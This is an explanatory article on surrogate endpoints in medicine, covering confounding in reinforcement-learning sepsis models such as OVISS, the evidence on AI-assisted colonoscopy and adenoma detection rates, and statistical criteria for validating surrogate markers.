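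A designer can reward an agent for signs of recovery, such as a fall in lactate (an acid that builds up when tissues are short of oxygen) or in the SOFA score, which rates failure in six organ systems from 0 to 24. These measures change during treatment, so the agent gets frequent feedback. Survival gives only one result per patient, and the agent has to learn which of perhaps a hundred decisions contributed to it. But a treatment can improve lactate or blood pressure without saving lives.

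The AI Clinician (2018), the best-known of the early systems, learned from intensive-care records, with survival as the reward. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) published further details of their method in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, partly because doctors and machine-learning researchers were used to such different approaches. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to advice from such systems, cites an estimate that they could reduce mortality from about 13% to about 5%. If that were true, a randomized trial would need only about 200 patients per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

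Such estimates are weak because doctors treat sicker patients differently. Suppose 700 patients are moderately ill and 10% of them will die, while 300 are severely ill and 50% will die. Suppose also that the vasopressor dose doesn't affect survival, but doctors give a low dose to 90% of the moderately ill and only 20% of the severely ill.

| | Deaths on a low dose | Deaths on a high dose |
|---|---|---|
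| Moderately ill | 63 of 630 (10%) | 7 of 70 (10%) |
| Severely ill | 30 of 60 (50%) | 120 of 240 (50%) |
| All patients | 93 of 690 (13%) | 127 of 310 (41%) |

An agent trained only on data about doses and deaths will learn to give low doses, although its reward is exactly what patients want. It would make the same mistake even if high doses helped. If they cut deaths among the severely ill from 50% to 40%, overall mortality would still be 33% on high doses and 13% on low ones. This is confounding, where a third factor (here, severity) affects both the treatment and the outcome. An agent in a simulator can avoid it by giving similar patients different doses, but medical records include only the treatments doctors chose.

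Researchers can correct for severity if the records show it. One method, inverse probability weighting, counts each patient as 1 divided by the probability of the treatment they received. In the example, severely ill patients had a 20% chance of a low dose, so each of the 60 who received one counts as five. After weighting, mortality is 22% on either dose, which is correct. If severity is missing from the records, every patient appears to have had the same 69% chance of a low dose, and the false difference in mortality remains after weighting.

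Confounding also affects a common test of these systems, which checks whether patients did better when their doctors happened to do what the system would have advised. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that mortality was mostly lower when doctors' doses were close to the model's. In the example, a useless policy of low doses for everyone would easily pass this test. Wang and colleagues similarly reported better glucose in patients whose insulin doses matched the system's advice, but some of those patients may simply have been easier to treat.

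### The OVISS study

The most prominent recent attempt to address these problems is *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). In septic shock, blood pressure stays dangerously low. Doctors normally start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add vasopressin, but there is little trial evidence on when to add it. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained a model on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to recommend each hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin.

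The reward combined death in the hospital with lactate, blood pressure, the SOFA score and the dose of norepinephrine. When Kalimouttou and colleagues applied the model to the records of 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals, it recommended starting vasopressin in 87% of the patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. It also recommended starting earlier, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for the doctors.

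The reward may partly explain why the model favored vasopressin so strongly. Adding a second vasopressor supports blood pressure and lets doctors use less norepinephrine, so it improves two parts of the reward almost automatically. It can also improve the SOFA score, because the original version counts norepinephrine but not vasopressin. According to *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, two large randomized trials, VASST and VANISH, confirmed that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine but did not find lower overall mortality. A model could therefore earn a higher reward by recommending vasopressin without reducing deaths.

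Kalimouttou and colleagues also examined deaths separately and found an adjusted odds ratio for death in the hospital of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91) when doctors' decisions matched the model's. All the patients received usual care, and the study compared those whose care happened to match the model's advice with those whose care did not. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* nevertheless presents the result as a 19% reduction compared with usual care. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care doctor quoted in the article, cautioned that the study does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

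The records also contain few patients whose treatment closely matched the model's recommendations. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the model recommended vasopressin and who eventually received it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour.

### Testing for hidden differences between patients

Doctors tend to add vasopressin when a patient is getting worse, so patients who start it at a low norepinephrine dose are often less ill. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports higher mortality among patients who started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or lactate levels. Rimawi attributes the difference to how ill these patients already were, not to the exact timing of the drug.

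Kalimouttou and colleagues adjusted for recorded severity with inverse probability weighting, but their data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. To judge how much such gaps matter, they calculated an E-value, the strength that an unrecorded factor would need to explain the whole result:

E = RR + √[RR × (RR − 1)]

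RR is the relative risk, or 1 divided by the relative risk if it is below 1. When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio gives a rough relative risk, so 0.81 becomes 0.90. Dividing 1 by 0.90 gives an RR of 1.11, and E is 1.46. A hidden factor could therefore explain the result if, after adjusting for the factors already in the analysis, it raised by 46% both patients' risk of death and their chance of receiving care that differed from the model's advice. A factor that raised both by about 27% (an E-value of 1.27) would be enough to bring the confidence interval up to 1. Late control of an infection could plausibly have effects of that size, so the E-value is not very reassuring.

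They also looked for associations that should not exist. In one test, they checked whether matching the model's advice predicted death in odd-numbered rather than even-numbered hours, and it did not (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). This test can expose errors in the analysis, but it is a poor test for confounding by severity, because severe illness makes death more likely in both odd and even hours. In another test, a rule that started vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began was not associated with mortality either (1.10, 0.94 to 1.30).

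The result was sensitive to choices in the model's design. When Kalimouttou and colleagues reduced the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). With hourly decisions, that change reduces the weight of an event 24 hours later from 79% to 29%. The association with mortality also lost statistical significance when the model made decisions every two hours, and when the five parts of the reward had equal weight. Among patients from the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, who made up about 60% of those at the other hospitals, adding details about the hospital and intensive-care unit to the analysis gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01).

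Most of these estimates still favor the model, so they don't show that its advice is wrong. But if a modest change in the reward or the timing can remove the association, 0.81 is not a reliable estimate of the benefit. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledged that confounding might have obscured the true effects, and said the model needs randomized trials before doctors use it at the bedside. They also had no information on survivors' later mental or physical functioning, which matters to patients and is missing from a reward based on hospital deaths.

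### Randomized trials of vasopressin

*ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians who read AI studies, compares OVISS with earlier randomized evidence. Pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs give a relative risk of death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04), and the guide advises caution because the benefit in OVISS was larger than expected. The results are closer than they look, because the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a relative risk of roughly 0.90 when deaths are this common, which is within the trials' interval. But most of those trials tested whether vasopressin helps, not when to start it.

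VASST offers some support for early use of vasopressin. Among its patients with less severe shock, 26.5% of those on vasopressin died within 28 days, compared with 35.7% of those on norepinephrine alone. However, Kalimouttou and colleagues note that the drug's effect did not differ significantly between less and more severe shock (p = 0.10), so the result may be due to chance.

*Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, nevertheless cites OVISS, alongside VASST and VANISH, in support of starting vasopressin earlier, at lower norepinephrine doses, though it acknowledges that the best timing remains uncertain.

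A randomized trial called VASSPR directly tests when to add vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* describes how 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between two policies in a random order. Under one, doctors add vasopressin when the other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute, and under the other they wait until 0.4. The main outcome is death from any cause within 28 days. Because the policy in force when a patient arrives is random, severity should not confound the comparison.

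VASSPR tests a fixed threshold rather than the OVISS model. If more patients survive with the lower threshold, doctors will have good reason to start vasopressin earlier, but they still won't know whether the model's hour-by-hour advice adds anything. Kalimouttou and colleagues think it does, because three simple rules they examined did worse than doctors' ordinary decisions. That comparison also came from observational records, so testing their view would require a trial that assigns some patients to the model's advice and others to a simple threshold.

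## AI-assisted colonoscopy and the polyp detection rate

Software that helps doctors find polyps in the bowel has had far more testing in patients than the insulin and sepsis systems. More than 40 randomized trials have compared colonoscopy with and without it, and their pooled results show that doctors find more polyps with it. But these trials did not measure whether fewer patients later developed cancer or died of it, so the software's benefit to patients is unproven. There is no evidence that it raises mortality, as encainide and torcetrapib did.

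In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a thin, flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining while withdrawing the camera. Most colorectal cancers develop from polyps, which are small growths on the lining. The most important precancerous kind is the adenoma. Sessile serrated lesions can also turn into cancer and are harder to see, while hyperplastic polyps are unlikely to become cancerous.

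A doctor's adenoma detection rate (ADR) is the percentage of their screening colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. It measures the doctor's work rather than the patient's body, so it is a proxy but not strictly a marker. Researchers use it like a surrogate endpoint because cancer after a colonoscopy is rare and takes years to appear. Finding a second or third adenoma in the same patient does not raise the ADR.

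### Detection rates and later cancer

Doctors with higher adenoma detection rates (ADRs) have fewer patients who later develop colorectal cancer. *Colonoscopy Quality Indicators in Transition* describes two influential studies. In one, patients whose doctors had an ADR below 20% were 10 to 12 times as likely to develop cancer between screenings as patients of other doctors. In the other, each percentage-point increase in ADR was associated with a 3% lower risk. *Key quality indicators in colonoscopy* reports that each point was also associated with 5% fewer deaths from these cancers, and that the risk of cancer kept falling even above an ADR of 40%.

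*Interval Colorectal Cancers in a Fecal Immunochemical Test–Based Screening Program* covers 172,536 people who had a colonoscopy after a stool test found hidden blood. The average adenoma detection rate (ADR) rose from 24.6% in 2004 to 51.3% in 2019, and cancers after colonoscopy fell from 3.46 to 1.04 per 1,000 people a year between 2004 and 2018. If the cancer rate fell by 3% for each added percentage point of ADR, the rise in ADR would account for a fall of about 56%. The actual fall was 70%, so other improvements in care may have contributed. Cross, Robbins and colleagues (2022), in *Higher Adenoma Detection Rates at Screening Associated With Lower Long-Term Colorectal Cancer*, found a similar pattern in 40,085 people a median of 17 years after sigmoidoscopy, which examines only the lower part of the bowel.

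These patients were not randomly assigned to doctors, but differences between patients are an unlikely explanation. A doctor who sees older people will find more adenomas, but older people also get more cancer, which would hide the link between higher detection and fewer cancers. It is harder to tell which part of a good doctor's work prevents the cancers.

### What the software does

Computer-aided detection (CADe) software analyzes live colonoscopy video and draws a box on the screen around anything that resembles a polyp. Developers train it on thousands of images of polyps. The doctor decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it. In *The AI in the room*, published by the British surgeons' association ASGBI, a surgeon recalls being irritated when the software flagged a flat lesion he had just passed over, then realizing that he had missed it.

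*Use of computer-assisted detection (CADe) colonoscopy in colorectal cancer screening and surveillance* (Bretthauer, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) gives pooled results from a review of 44 trials with more than 30,000 patients. An advanced adenoma is large or looks more dangerous under the microscope.

| | Without software | With software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with at least one adenoma (the ADR) | 36.7% | 44.7% |
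| Patients with an advanced adenoma or advanced serrated lesion | 11.5% | 12.7% |
| Patients with a polyp that could not become cancer | 28.8% | 34.0% |
| Adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Advanced adenomas per colonoscopy | 0.12 | 0.13 |
| Adenomas missed | 35% | 16% |

The software halved the number of missed adenomas in six trials in which doctors examined each patient twice in a row. However, most of the extra adenomas found with the software were not advanced. Without it, about 18% of the adenomas that doctors found were advanced. With it, they found 0.22 more adenomas per colonoscopy, of which only 0.01, or about one in 20, were advanced. The confidence interval for the difference in advanced adenomas runs from 0.01 fewer to 0.02 more per colonoscopy, so the software may not have helped doctors find more of them.

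With the software, doctors also found a polyp that could not become cancer in about five more patients in every hundred. Doctors often remove these polyps because they can't identify them with certainty by sight, so the patient has an unnecessary removal and the laboratory may have an extra sample to examine. The software lengthened the inspection by only about half a minute.

Evidence is mixed on whether AI helps doctors find large polyps as well as small ones. *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy* lists an early analysis of five trials in which doctors using AI found 69% more adenomas of 5 mm or less and 46% more of those over 10 mm (confidence interval 4% to 106%). Later reviews are less favorable for large adenomas. Downes, Dadswell and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-aided polyp detection and characterisation systems to support colonoscopy*, analyzed each product separately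 and found that none significantly increased the detection of advanced adenomas or serrated lesions. There is less data on each product than on all of them combined, so the analysis may have missed a real effect. The 44-trial analysis did find a significant increase in advanced lesions (relative risk 1.16, 1.02 to 1.32), but it pooled different products.

Some large or realistic trials found little difference between colonoscopy with and without the software. In a Spanish trial of 3,213 people with positive stool tests, doctors found advanced lesions in 34.8% of patients with the software and 34.6% without it, according to HealthDay's *AI Does Not Improve Advanced Colorectal Neoplasia Detection Rate*. The ADR did not improve either. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports an ADR of 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it among 497 patients of experienced doctors,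 though doctors using the software found more serrated lesions. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, studied 1,356 people at hospitals where ADRs were already high. Detection rose significantly only among people with positive stool tests, mainly because doctors found more very small adenomas. These patients then qualified for more frequent follow-up.

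Doctors in the trials also knew when they were using the software. Downes and colleagues point out that doctors may work differently when they know researchers are observing them, so the results may not match ordinary practice.

### Why a higher rate may prevent fewer cancers

If the software's effect on cancer followed the observational pattern, an eight-point rise in ADR would reduce later cancers by about 22%:

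1 − 0.97^8 ≈ 0.22

But the doctors in the older studies had achieved high rates without software. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect or characterise colorectal polyps* (2026), guidance from the body that advises England's health service, reports experts' concern that this evidence may not apply when doctors use software. They thought better technique probably explained the earlier link. A doctor who looks behind every fold sees more of the bowel and finds more polyps of every kind. Software can only mark what the camera shows, so it will miss a dangerous polyp behind a fold the doctor never checks.

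Doctors are also less likely to miss large adenomas, so software has more small ones left to find. One of NICE's experts estimated that less than 0.1% of polyps under 5 mm become cancer. The number of cancers prevented therefore depends on the kind of polyp:

cancers prevented = Σ (extra polyps removed × chance that each would have become cancer)

where the sum covers each kind of polyp. Suppose an advanced adenoma has a 5% chance of becoming cancer and a small one has a 0.1% chance. A doctor improves their technique and finds adenomas in 80 more patients per 1,000, with one in five of them advanced, about the usual mix. Removing 16 advanced and 64 small adenomas prevents about 0.86 cancers. Another doctor achieves the same rise with software, but only four of the 80 are advanced. This prevents about 0.28 cancers, a third as many, although both doctors' ADRs rose by eight points.

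The four advanced adenomas among the 80 match the trials' figure of one in 20. But the pooled trials found 12 more patients per 1,000 with an advanced lesion. If 12 of the 80 were advanced, the software would prevent 0.67 cancers, more than three-quarters of the benefit of better technique. The estimate depends almost entirely on the number of advanced lesions, which the trials measured least precisely.

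Finding small adenomas has some value because some grow into advanced ones, as Downes and colleagues note. But the benefit of removing them may take more than ten years to appear, and a later colonoscopy might have caught them anyway. Serrated lesions also matter. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sessile Serrated Lesion Detection Rate and Colorectal Cancer Risk and Mortality*, found that later cancer was 31% less common among patients whose doctors were in the top quarter for detecting these lesions than among patients whose doctors were in the bottom quarter. A careful doctor may be good at finding both, but software could raise the ADR without helping much with serrated lesions. A clinic that judged its doctors only by ADR would not notice the difference.

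Shahnaz Sultan, who led a US guideline panel on the software, said in a press release that it currently finds "easy-to-detect lesions" (quoted in Patient Care Online, 2025). She wants later versions to find the polyps that doctors struggle to see.

### Modeled cancers and deaths

Without an outcome trial, guideline panels have relied on a simulation. Hassan, Repici and colleagues modeled ten years of screening in people in their sixties. Bretthauer and colleagues give the results per 10,000 people.

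| | Without software | With software | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal cancers | 82 | 71 | 11 fewer (35 fewer to 17 more) |
| Deaths from colorectal cancer | 15 | 13 | 2 fewer (10 fewer to 18 more) |
| People needing follow-up colonoscopy | 2,645 | 3,280 | 635 more (582 to 688 more) |

On these figures, about 58 more people would need follow-up colonoscopies for each cancer prevented, and more than 300 for each death prevented. People who had a colonoscopy after a positive stool test benefited even less. HospiMedica's *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Detects More Polyps but Has Modest Effect on Cancer Risk* reports that their ten-year cancer risk fell only from 5.82% to 5.77%.

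The intervals for cancers and deaths include an increase, but this reflects uncertainty in the model and is not evidence that the software harms anyone. The model took its link between ADR and cancer from observational data, so it assumed that the same link holds when doctors use the software, which NICE's experts doubted. If the extra polyps are less dangerous than those a careful doctor finds, the true benefit is probably smaller than 11 cancers per 10,000. The extra follow-up is much more certain, because it depends on how many adenomas doctors find and not on whether those adenomas would have become cancer.

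The model predicted no additional bowel perforations and only one additional case of bleeding per 10,000. Doctors might also come to rely on the software and look less carefully without it. NICE's experts knew of studies in which ADRs fell below their original level after clinics stopped using it, but the committee thought other changes, such as a different mix of patients, could explain the fall.

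### The guideline disagreement

In 2025 three guideline panels each reached a different conclusion from much the same evidence. The BMJ's guideline, *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy* (2025), recommended against routine use of the software. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) had worked with the BMJ on the evidence but made no recommendation either way. The Hospitalist (2025) reports that the AGA panel was very uncertain about several critical long-term outcomes.

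The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy used the BMJ panel's evidence and recommended the software for screening and for follow-up after earlier polyps. Its panel voted 13 to 6, and nobody with a financial interest in the products could vote. Both the BMJ and the European recommendations are weak, meaning a well-informed patient could reasonably choose either way.

Bretthauer and colleagues describe both sides of the European vote. Supporters gave more weight to the possibility of avoiding cancer and death, even though the benefit was small and uncertain. For someone already having a colonoscopy, the software adds little time and no apparent physical danger. Opponents gave more weight to the much more likely burdens of additional colonoscopies, anxiety, and the removal of polyps that would never have caused trouble. Both sides were guessing what informed patients would prefer,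 because the BMJ panel had found no studies of patients' preferences about the software.

The BMJ panel's caution is easier to defend for routine use, because the evidence that AI-assisted colonoscopy leads to more follow-up is stronger than the evidence that it reduces cancer. But a patient who accepts the extra follow-up for a possible reduction in cancer risk isn't making a mistake.

In March 2026, NICE allowed the health service to use six products for four years, provided that the companies collect evidence on later cancers, the size and type of polyps found, and changes in patients' care. NICE can withdraw its support if they don't, an arrangement that resembles the FDA's accelerated approval of drugs. The products appeared cost-effective in NICE's economic model, but each had only about a 50% probability of actually being so. NICE's *Evidence generation plan* (2025), a draft that covered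 five of the products, listed "no evidence" on later cancer rates for any of them.

### The ACCEPT trial

An outcome trial called ACCEPT is under way. It randomly assigns people to colonoscopy with or without the software, and its long-term primary endpoints are colorectal cancer and deaths from it. The University of Oslo's *Quality of cancer screening programmes* reports that the trial began in Poland in November 2021, expanded to Spain, Italy, Denmark, Sweden and Japan, and had 10,000 participants by April 2024.

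A trial would need about 98,000 patients in each group, followed for ten years, to have an 80% chance of detecting the modeled fall from 82 to 71 cancers per 10,000. CORDIS's *A smart way to improve the diagnosis and therapy of colorectal cancer* describes plans for a trial with 222,000 participants under OperA, an EU-funded project whose coordinator also speaks for ACCEPT. That would be large enough to detect that fall in cancers, but detecting a fall from 15 to 13 deaths per 10,000 would take about 1.1 million people.

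The project's description also predicts up to 6,000 fewer deaths a year once the software is in wide use in Europe. At two deaths prevented per 10,000 people, that would take 30 million colonoscopies with the software every year. Colonoscopy itself did not clearly reduce deaths in a large trial that compared it with no screening. HMP Global Learning Network's *13 year trial finds colonoscopy lowers colorectal cancer incidence* reports that the screening group had significantly fewer colorectal cancers after 13 years. In that group, 0.41% had died of colorectal cancer, compared with 0.47% of the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

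## When a change in a marker shows a change in outcome

Encainide, rosiglitazone and torcetrapib all improved the markers doctors were watching, but they did not all fail for the same reason. An invented example helps separate the possible reasons.

Suppose 5% of patients with a high reading on some marker die within a year, compared with 2% of people with a low reading. Among 1,000 patients with a high reading, 50 would be expected to die. A new drug lowers the reading in 800 of them. A researcher who assumes that their risk falls to 2% would predict 16 deaths in that group and 10 among the 200 whose reading stays high, for a total of 26 instead of 50.

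Now suppose the drug also has an off-target effect that adds three percentage points to everyone's risk. That causes 30 more deaths, for a total of 56. More patients die than without treatment, even though high readings were dangerous and the drug lowered them. If the marker was only a sign of damage, lowering it saves nobody, and with the off-target effect 80 patients die.

The general formula is

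deaths = 50 − 24c + 10h

where c is the share of the gap in risk between high and low readings that the marker itself causes, and h is the off-target risk in percentage points. If the marker causes the whole gap, lowering it in 800 patients prevents 24 deaths.

| Role of the marker | Deaths with no off-target effect | Deaths with an off-target effect of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Causes the whole gap in risk (c = 1) | 26 | 56 |
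| One cause among several (c = ⅓) | 42 | 72 |
| Only a sign of damage (c = 0) | 50 | 80 |

In all six cases, a short trial that measured only the marker would show a lower reading in 800 of 1,000 patients. When the marker contributes less to the disease, a smaller off-target harm cancels the drug's benefit. If the marker causes the whole gap, the drug saves lives as long as its off-target risk is below 2.4 points, but that limit falls to 0.8 points if the marker causes a third of the gap.

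### Where the drug cases fit

*When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes* (2020), a statistical guide in JAMA, similarly explains that surrogates fail because a disease can have several causal pathways and a treatment can have several mechanisms of action. The trials of heart, diabetes and kidney treatments can be sorted by the same two questions.

| Treatment and marker | Is the marker a cause of the outcome? | Did the treatment do harm by another route? |
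|---|---|---|
| Encainide and flecainide, premature beats | Unknown | Almost certainly, probably by slowing the heart's electrical wave |
| Rosiglitazone, HbA1c | Probably one cause among several | Yes for heart failure (fluid retention), disputed for heart attacks |
| Intensive glucose control in ACCORD, HbA1c | Probably one cause among several | Unknown |
| Clofibrate, cholesterol | Yes | Probably, but gallstones explain only some of the deaths |
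| Torcetrapib, HDL and LDL | LDL yes, HDL probably not | Yes, but blood pressure explains only part of the harm |
| Dalcetrapib, HDL | Probably not | No sign of it |
| Epoetin and darbepoetin, hemoglobin | Low hemoglobin is partly a sign of illness | Unknown, since either the dose or the high hemoglobin could be harmful |

Researchers sometimes fill the gaps in this table too confidently. In *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials*, Cummings and Kritchevsky (2022) conclude from ACCORD that intensive treatment must have had harmful effects besides the change in HbA1c. That is plausible, but ACCORD's investigators looked for such an effect and could not identify one.

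Hemoglobin could also fail as a surrogate in a way the formula leaves out, because the formula assumes that a lower reading is always safer, or at least no worse. If very low and normal hemoglobin are both dangerous for kidney patients, partly correcting anemia could help them and fully correcting it could hurt them, even if the treatment has no off-target effects.

A marker can also miss the property that matters. Fluoride increased bone density in people with osteoporosis but also increased fractures. A physician's blog post, *using surrogate markers for disease* (2024), attributes this to the denser bone being more brittle. Cummings and Kritchevsky describe a milder failure with MK-0773, a drug for muscle loss in old age. The drug substantially increased lean body mass but did not improve leg strength or walking speed, perhaps because lean mass is a poor measure of muscle.

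### Prentice's condition

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first influential statistical definition of a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the marker and the outcome, the marker must predict the outcome, and a further condition must hold:

P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S)

Once we know a patient's marker, learning which treatment they received must not change our estimate of their chance of dying. Statisticians write this condition as T ⊥ Y | S, meaning that the treatment (T) and the outcome (Y) are independent given the marker (S).

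In the invented example with 56 deaths, people with a low reading have a 2% risk without the drug and a 5% risk with it, so the condition isn't met. It also isn't met if the marker is only a sign of damage, because patients whose reading drops because of the drug still have a 5% risk, while people with naturally low readings have a 2% risk.

The condition is hard to verify because researchers have to count deaths to check it, and once they have counted enough, they no longer need a surrogate for that drug. It also requires a difference of exactly zero, which no trial can prove. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a half-point excess in deaths on the drug (2.5% against 2.0%), researchers would need about 13,800 patients with low readings in each group. To detect the drug's whole predicted effect, a drop in deaths from 5% to 2.6%, they would need only about 1,000 patients per group.

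Even if treated and untreated patients with the same marker reading had identical outcomes, that would not prove that the marker is responsible for the benefit. Researchers who compare these patients lose the protection of randomization, because patients whose reading falls without the drug may be healthier than those who needed the drug to lower it. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's model leaves out such shared causes of the marker and the outcome.

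Prentice's condition is also stricter than medicine needs. *Proxy Praxis* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants faster drug development, calls it too rigid because a treatment's whole effect rarely passes through one marker. A blood-pressure drug that prevents many strokes and causes a few falls would fail the condition, even though blood pressure would have predicted most of what matters about the drug.

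### The surrogate paradox

A surrogate paradox occurs when a treatment improves the marker and a better marker is associated with a better outcome, but the treatment worsens the outcome. The obvious cause is an off-target effect, as in the example with 56 deaths. But the paradox can occur even if the treatment affects the outcome only through the marker.

*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2016) repeats an invented example about an antiarrhythmic drug. Applying the example's probabilities to 1,000 patients gives these numbers.

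| | Patients who need a normal rhythm to survive | Other patients | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of patients | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Normal rhythm without the drug | 294 | 14 | 308 |
| Normal rhythm with the drug | 237 | 693 | 930 |
| Survivors without the drug | 288 | 686 | 974 |
| Survivors with the drug | 232 | 693 | 925 |

A normal rhythm improves survival by 30 percentage points on average, and the drug gives 622 more patients a normal rhythm. But nearly all the patients whose rhythm it corrects would have survived anyway. The drug also disturbs the rhythm of 57 patients who need a normal one to survive, and 49 more people die overall. This probably isn't what happened in CAST, because the investigators randomized only patients whose premature beats the drug had already suppressed.

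*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions that the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele suggested for judging the danger. Might the treatment harm patients by a route that bypasses the marker? Might something else explain why the marker and the outcome go together? Might the treatment change the marker in different people from those whose outcome depends on it? If the answer to each is "probably not", doctors can trust the marker more. But the answers are judgments, and many cardiologists in the 1980s would probably have answered "probably not" to all three about premature beats.

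Statisticians have looked for conditions that rule the paradox out. Ma, Yin and colleagues (2017), in *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox*, describe one set, in which f(s, t) is the average outcome of patients with marker s on treatment t, and higher values of both marker and outcome are better. Patients with better markers must do at least as well as others in one of the groups, say the untreated one. At every level of the marker, treated patients must do at least as well as untreated ones. If the drug also shifts the whole range of readings upward, then

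average of f(S₁, 1) ≥ average of f(S₁, 0) ≥ average of f(S₀, 0)

where S₁ and S₀ are the readings with and without the drug. The left side is the average outcome with the drug and the right side is the average outcome without it, so the drug cannot do harm on average. The requirement that treated patients do as well as untreated ones at every marker level is the difficult part. It rules out off-target harm, and researchers cannot check it without counting outcomes in treated patients.

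Yin and colleagues propose a condition that researchers can check in a new trial without outcome data. They assume that the drug acts only through the marker, and they take the death rate without the drug and the marker's average effect on deaths from earlier studies. If every untreated patient has a high reading, lowering the marker must improve survival by more percentage points than the untreated death rate, or by more than the share of treated patients whose reading stays high. In the invented example, those limits are 5 and 20 points, but lowering the marker improves survival by only 3 points. The improvement could never exceed 5 points because only 5% of untreated patients die.

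No drug could pass in that example, because the condition guards against a very unlucky case. For example, lowering the marker might save all 50 patients who would otherwise die but kill 20 others, and the drug might lower it in those 20 and in none of the 50. Yin and colleagues show that no weaker condition could guarantee safety from the same data. So when deaths are uncommon, doctors who rely on a marker must also rely on biology to dismiss such cases.

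An average benefit can also hide harm to individuals. Ma and colleagues constructed a case in which Prentice's condition holds exactly, the drug worsens nobody's marker, and improving the marker does not directly harm anyone. The drug improves the average outcome by three percentage points, but it harms 23.5% of patients and helps 26.5%. They compare this to warfarin, which prevents strokes in many patients with an irregular heartbeat but causes fatal bleeding in some.

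### Validation across trials

No single trial can validate a marker for other drugs, so statisticians now mostly compare many trials. Hughes, Thiébaut and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers*, trace this method to work published in 2000 that separated two questions: whether patients with better markers have better outcomes (the individual level), and whether treatments that improve the marker more also improve the outcome more (the trial level).

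A marker can predict how long patients live even when changing it with treatment does not help them live longer. In the Normal Hematocrit trial, kidney patients with higher hemoglobin lived longer within each group, but raising the hemoglobin target did not reduce deaths. A regulator deciding on a new drug needs trial-level evidence on whether changing the marker with treatment changes the outcome.

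To get it, researchers treat each trial as one point on a graph and fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on marker

The slope b is the extra benefit associated with each unit of improvement in the marker. The intercept a is the predicted effect of a treatment that does not change the marker, so it should be near zero. R² is the share of the variation in outcome effects that the line accounts for, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. Because each treatment's effect comes from a randomized comparison, the pattern cannot arise merely because healthier patients have better markers. However, drugs were not assigned to trials at random, and those that change the marker most may differ in other ways.

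The line also gives a minimum target for a new drug. Suppose each unit of improvement in a marker goes with 1.2% fewer deaths, and predictions for a new trial have a margin of error of 18 percentage points. A drug must improve the marker by at least 15 units before the prediction rules out an increase in deaths. Statisticians call this minimum the surrogate threshold effect. A small but statistically significant change in a good marker may therefore fall well short of what a regulator should want.

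That margin must describe the next trial, not just the average of past ones. Hughes and colleagues measure a marker's error as the difference between a treatment's effect on the outcome and its effect on the marker, with both expressed on a scale from 0 to 1. The range for a new trial is

average error ± q × √(s² + τ²)

where s is the uncertainty in the average, τ is how much the true error varies from trial to trial, and q is a multiplier that depends on the number of trials. Suppose ten trials have an average error of 0.02, with s = 0.01 and τ = 0.05, which makes q about 2.26. The average error is then somewhere between about 0 and 0.04, which looks excellent. But the error in the next trial could be anywhere from −0.10 to 0.14. A confidence interval that leaves out τ makes the marker look much more reliable than it is.

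Bone density has been validated as a surrogate for fractures. Cummings and Kritchevsky report an R² of 0.73 between the increase in hip bone density and the reduction in hip fractures in trials of drugs that slow bone breakdown. They expect that new osteoporosis drugs could be tested in a few hundred people over two years instead of 5,000 to 10,000 people over three to five years. According to the Institute for Progress, the FDA qualified bone density as a surrogate on December 19, 2025, more than 12 years after researchers began the effort.

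Fluoride also increased bone density, so a regulator who applied the regression line to it would have wrongly predicted fewer fractures. An R² of 0.73 from one type of drug is strong evidence about the next drug of that type, but much weaker evidence about a drug that builds bone in a new way.

### How many markers have this evidence

In *Associations Between Surrogate Markers and Clinical Outcomes for Nononcologic Chronic Disease Treatments* (2024), Joshua Wallach and colleagues searched for meta-analyses that compared treatments' effects on a marker with their effects on a clinical outcome. They covered 37 markers from the FDA's table, for 32 chronic diseases other than cancer. They found no meta-analyses for 22 of the markers (59%). For the other 15, they found 54, which typically combined about 18 trials and 90,000 patients.

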